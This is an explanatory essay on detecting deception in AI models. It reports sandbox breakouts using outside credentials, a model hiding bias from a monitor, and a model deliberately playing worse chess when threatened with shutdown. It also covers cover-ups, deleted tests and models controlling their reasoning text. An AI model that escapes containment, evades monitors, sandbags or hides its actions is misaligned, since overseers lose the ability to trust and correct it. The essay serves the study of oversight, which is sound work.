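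Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it is being tested complicates one of its best results. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and most could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of the improvement could come from the model recognising the test. Opus 5.5 is evidence against this being the main explanation, because it used outside credentials or files in only 3.3% of scenarios and voiced suspicion less often. Repeating the scenarios with the model's internal signal for being tested suppressed would be a more direct check.

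### Why deception is hard to label

To find out whether a detector can tell when a model is being deceptive, a developer would run it on examples of deception and of honesty and count the mistakes, as the Michigan researchers did with sepsis. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody has these examples. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Developers can find simpler misleading behaviour, such as flattery, with ordinary tests and train it away, but a system that deceives strategically might also deceive the people testing it.

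A doctor can eventually find out whether a patient had an infection, although the sepsis example showed that the answer can depend heavily on the definition. Labeling a statement as strategic deception is harder because it requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith and colleagues describe three obstacles to labeling deception.

Animals can deceive without a plan. A stick insect fools predators with its body, and an opossum does so by playing dead. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the opponent will think. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and such a model is probably more like the opossum than the poker player. The sleeper agent models may also have simply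 learned to respond to a date.

A harder case is a model that learned to assess loan applications by summarising each one for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. Training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have worked out how to hide its bias, or picked up a habit of sounding harsher about some people. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but the summaries would look the same either way.

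Chatbots are usually honest by default, so researchers who need examples of deception often write a scenario that calls for it. A model told to act as a company's spokesman may then deny a fact it knows. It is unclear whether that is deception or acting, and MASK, a popular honesty test, includes prompts like this. Anthropic met the same ambiguity in September, when Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models because it more readily followed instructions to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake. Its reasoning included statements that the claim was false and that repeating it would do little harm. Anthropic counts this as less honest, though it could also be seen as acting from a script rather than lying.

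**Changed beliefs.** Researchers often infer what a model believes from its answer to a question in a neutral setting, then treat a different answer elsewhere as a lie. But a prompt can also change what the model believes, so the different answer may be honest.

Testers can sometimes tell whether misleading behaviour is planned or a reflex by changing the situation. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit. With a language model, testers can change the prompt as often as they like and see whether the misleading behaviour changes with the listener's beliefs. Smith and colleagues recommend this test, but each case takes careful work, and testers must again establish what the model believes.

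These obstacles apply to any method of detecting deception, including asking a model whether it has just lied. For Anthropic's readings, they mean that a feature named "strategic manipulation" may respond to the topic of manipulation, a habit of manipulating or a plan to manipulate, and nobody has a set of confirmed plans to test it on. Claims about evaluation awareness are somewhat easier to check, because researchers know whether a conversation was a test, though they cannot be certain whether the model recognized it as one.

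### Partial ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think all of them are worth pursuing, but that together they are probably not enough.

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false and ignore its intentions. This removes the question of motive and keeps the question of belief.
- They could take labels from the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but it would fail for a model whose reasoning leaves out the deception. Anthropic's training episodes with the macros and the deleted test may already be cases of this, and Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling what it writes while reasoning.
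- They could train models to deceive. Knowing how somebody trained a model does not settle what it believes or why it acts.
- They could collect deception that happens in real use. Such cases can be very rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts.
- They could train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on complicated ones. Machine learning often generalises in this way, but confirming that it has done so takes some complicated cases with reliable labels.

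A good reply to the whole argument, which Smith and colleagues partly make, is that a detector that is right only somewhat more often than chance could still be useful, for instance to choose which transcripts people should read. Anthropic uses its features in roughly this way. A false alarm then takes up some of a reviewer's time, and accuracy matters less than it would if an alarm alone could stop a release. The problem remains if a developer wants to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a model is honest, because that requires knowing how many deceptions the detector misses.

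### Twelve ways to make a model lie

To supply the missing examples, a team that included two Anthropic researchers collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of open models (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, August 2026). The answers came from 12 settings that pressure a model to say something false. The team asked each question neutrally to record what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure. If the two answers conflicted, the second was a candidate lie.

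In one setting, the model solved chess problems. When the prompt contained no threat, it found the move that leads to checkmate in two. When the prompt warned that playing above a certain standard would lead to permanent shutdown, it chose a worse move and kept that move when asked to reconsider. Other settings invited the model to agree with a user's mistake, deny an ability, or speak for a company with something to hide.

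The team first labeled cases using simple signals, such as a drop in performance under pressure, but these were unreliable. A model may change its answer for no particular reason and be wrongly labeled as lying. The researchers then gave another model, GPT-5, the full information about each case and asked it to judge. About a quarter of the labels changed, and 46% changed in the setting that tested whether a model judges a message differently when told the message is its own. The new labels often agreed better with the researchers' own reading of a random sample, but people did not check the whole set, and the team still finds it hard to trust even its best labels.

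Errors on that scale would badly distort a test of a detector. Suppose a quarter of the examples labelled as lies were really honest and a quarter of those labelled honest were really lies. If one example is drawn from each group, both labels are right about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and a perfect detector ranks the pair in the order the labels imply. In another 37.5% of draws, the two examples are really of the same kind, so the detector's ranking matches the labels half the time on average. Its AUC is therefore 0.75, and a perfect detector would look mediocre. Faulty labels can also inflate a score, since a detector trained on them can learn the labelling errors and score well by reproducing them.

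Hopkins and colleagues used the corrected labels to train detectors from Gemma 3, a family of open models, to judge from transcripts whether a model had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. A detector trained on a model's denials that it could do one task worked well on deliberately bad chess, which also involves feigning inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The detectors seem to have learned surface features of each setting.

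This counts against the hope that simple cases will generalise, at least for detectors that read text. These detectors did not use activations, so the result does not show how a probe would have done. The labels are also open to doubt, because Hopkins and colleagues point out that some of their "lies" may be the reflexes and changed beliefs that Smith and colleagues warned about. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marks the right answer. When the researchers put the star on a wrong answer, the model chose it and gave a scientific-sounding justification that left out the star. This looks like a lie about its reasons, but if the part of the network that writes explanations has no access to what caused the choice, the model was making up a reason without concealing the real one.

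The best results came without special training, from asking Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, whether a transcript contained a lie. Its AUC was 0.98 to 0.99. Models generally did better when asked about another AI's conduct than about their own, perhaps because a model playing a part tends to stay in character. The high score is encouraging for developers who monitor text, but some of the settings were easy because the prompt told the model to lie and the detector could read the prompt. The large model's verdicts may also match the labels partly because another large model decided those labels from much of the same text.
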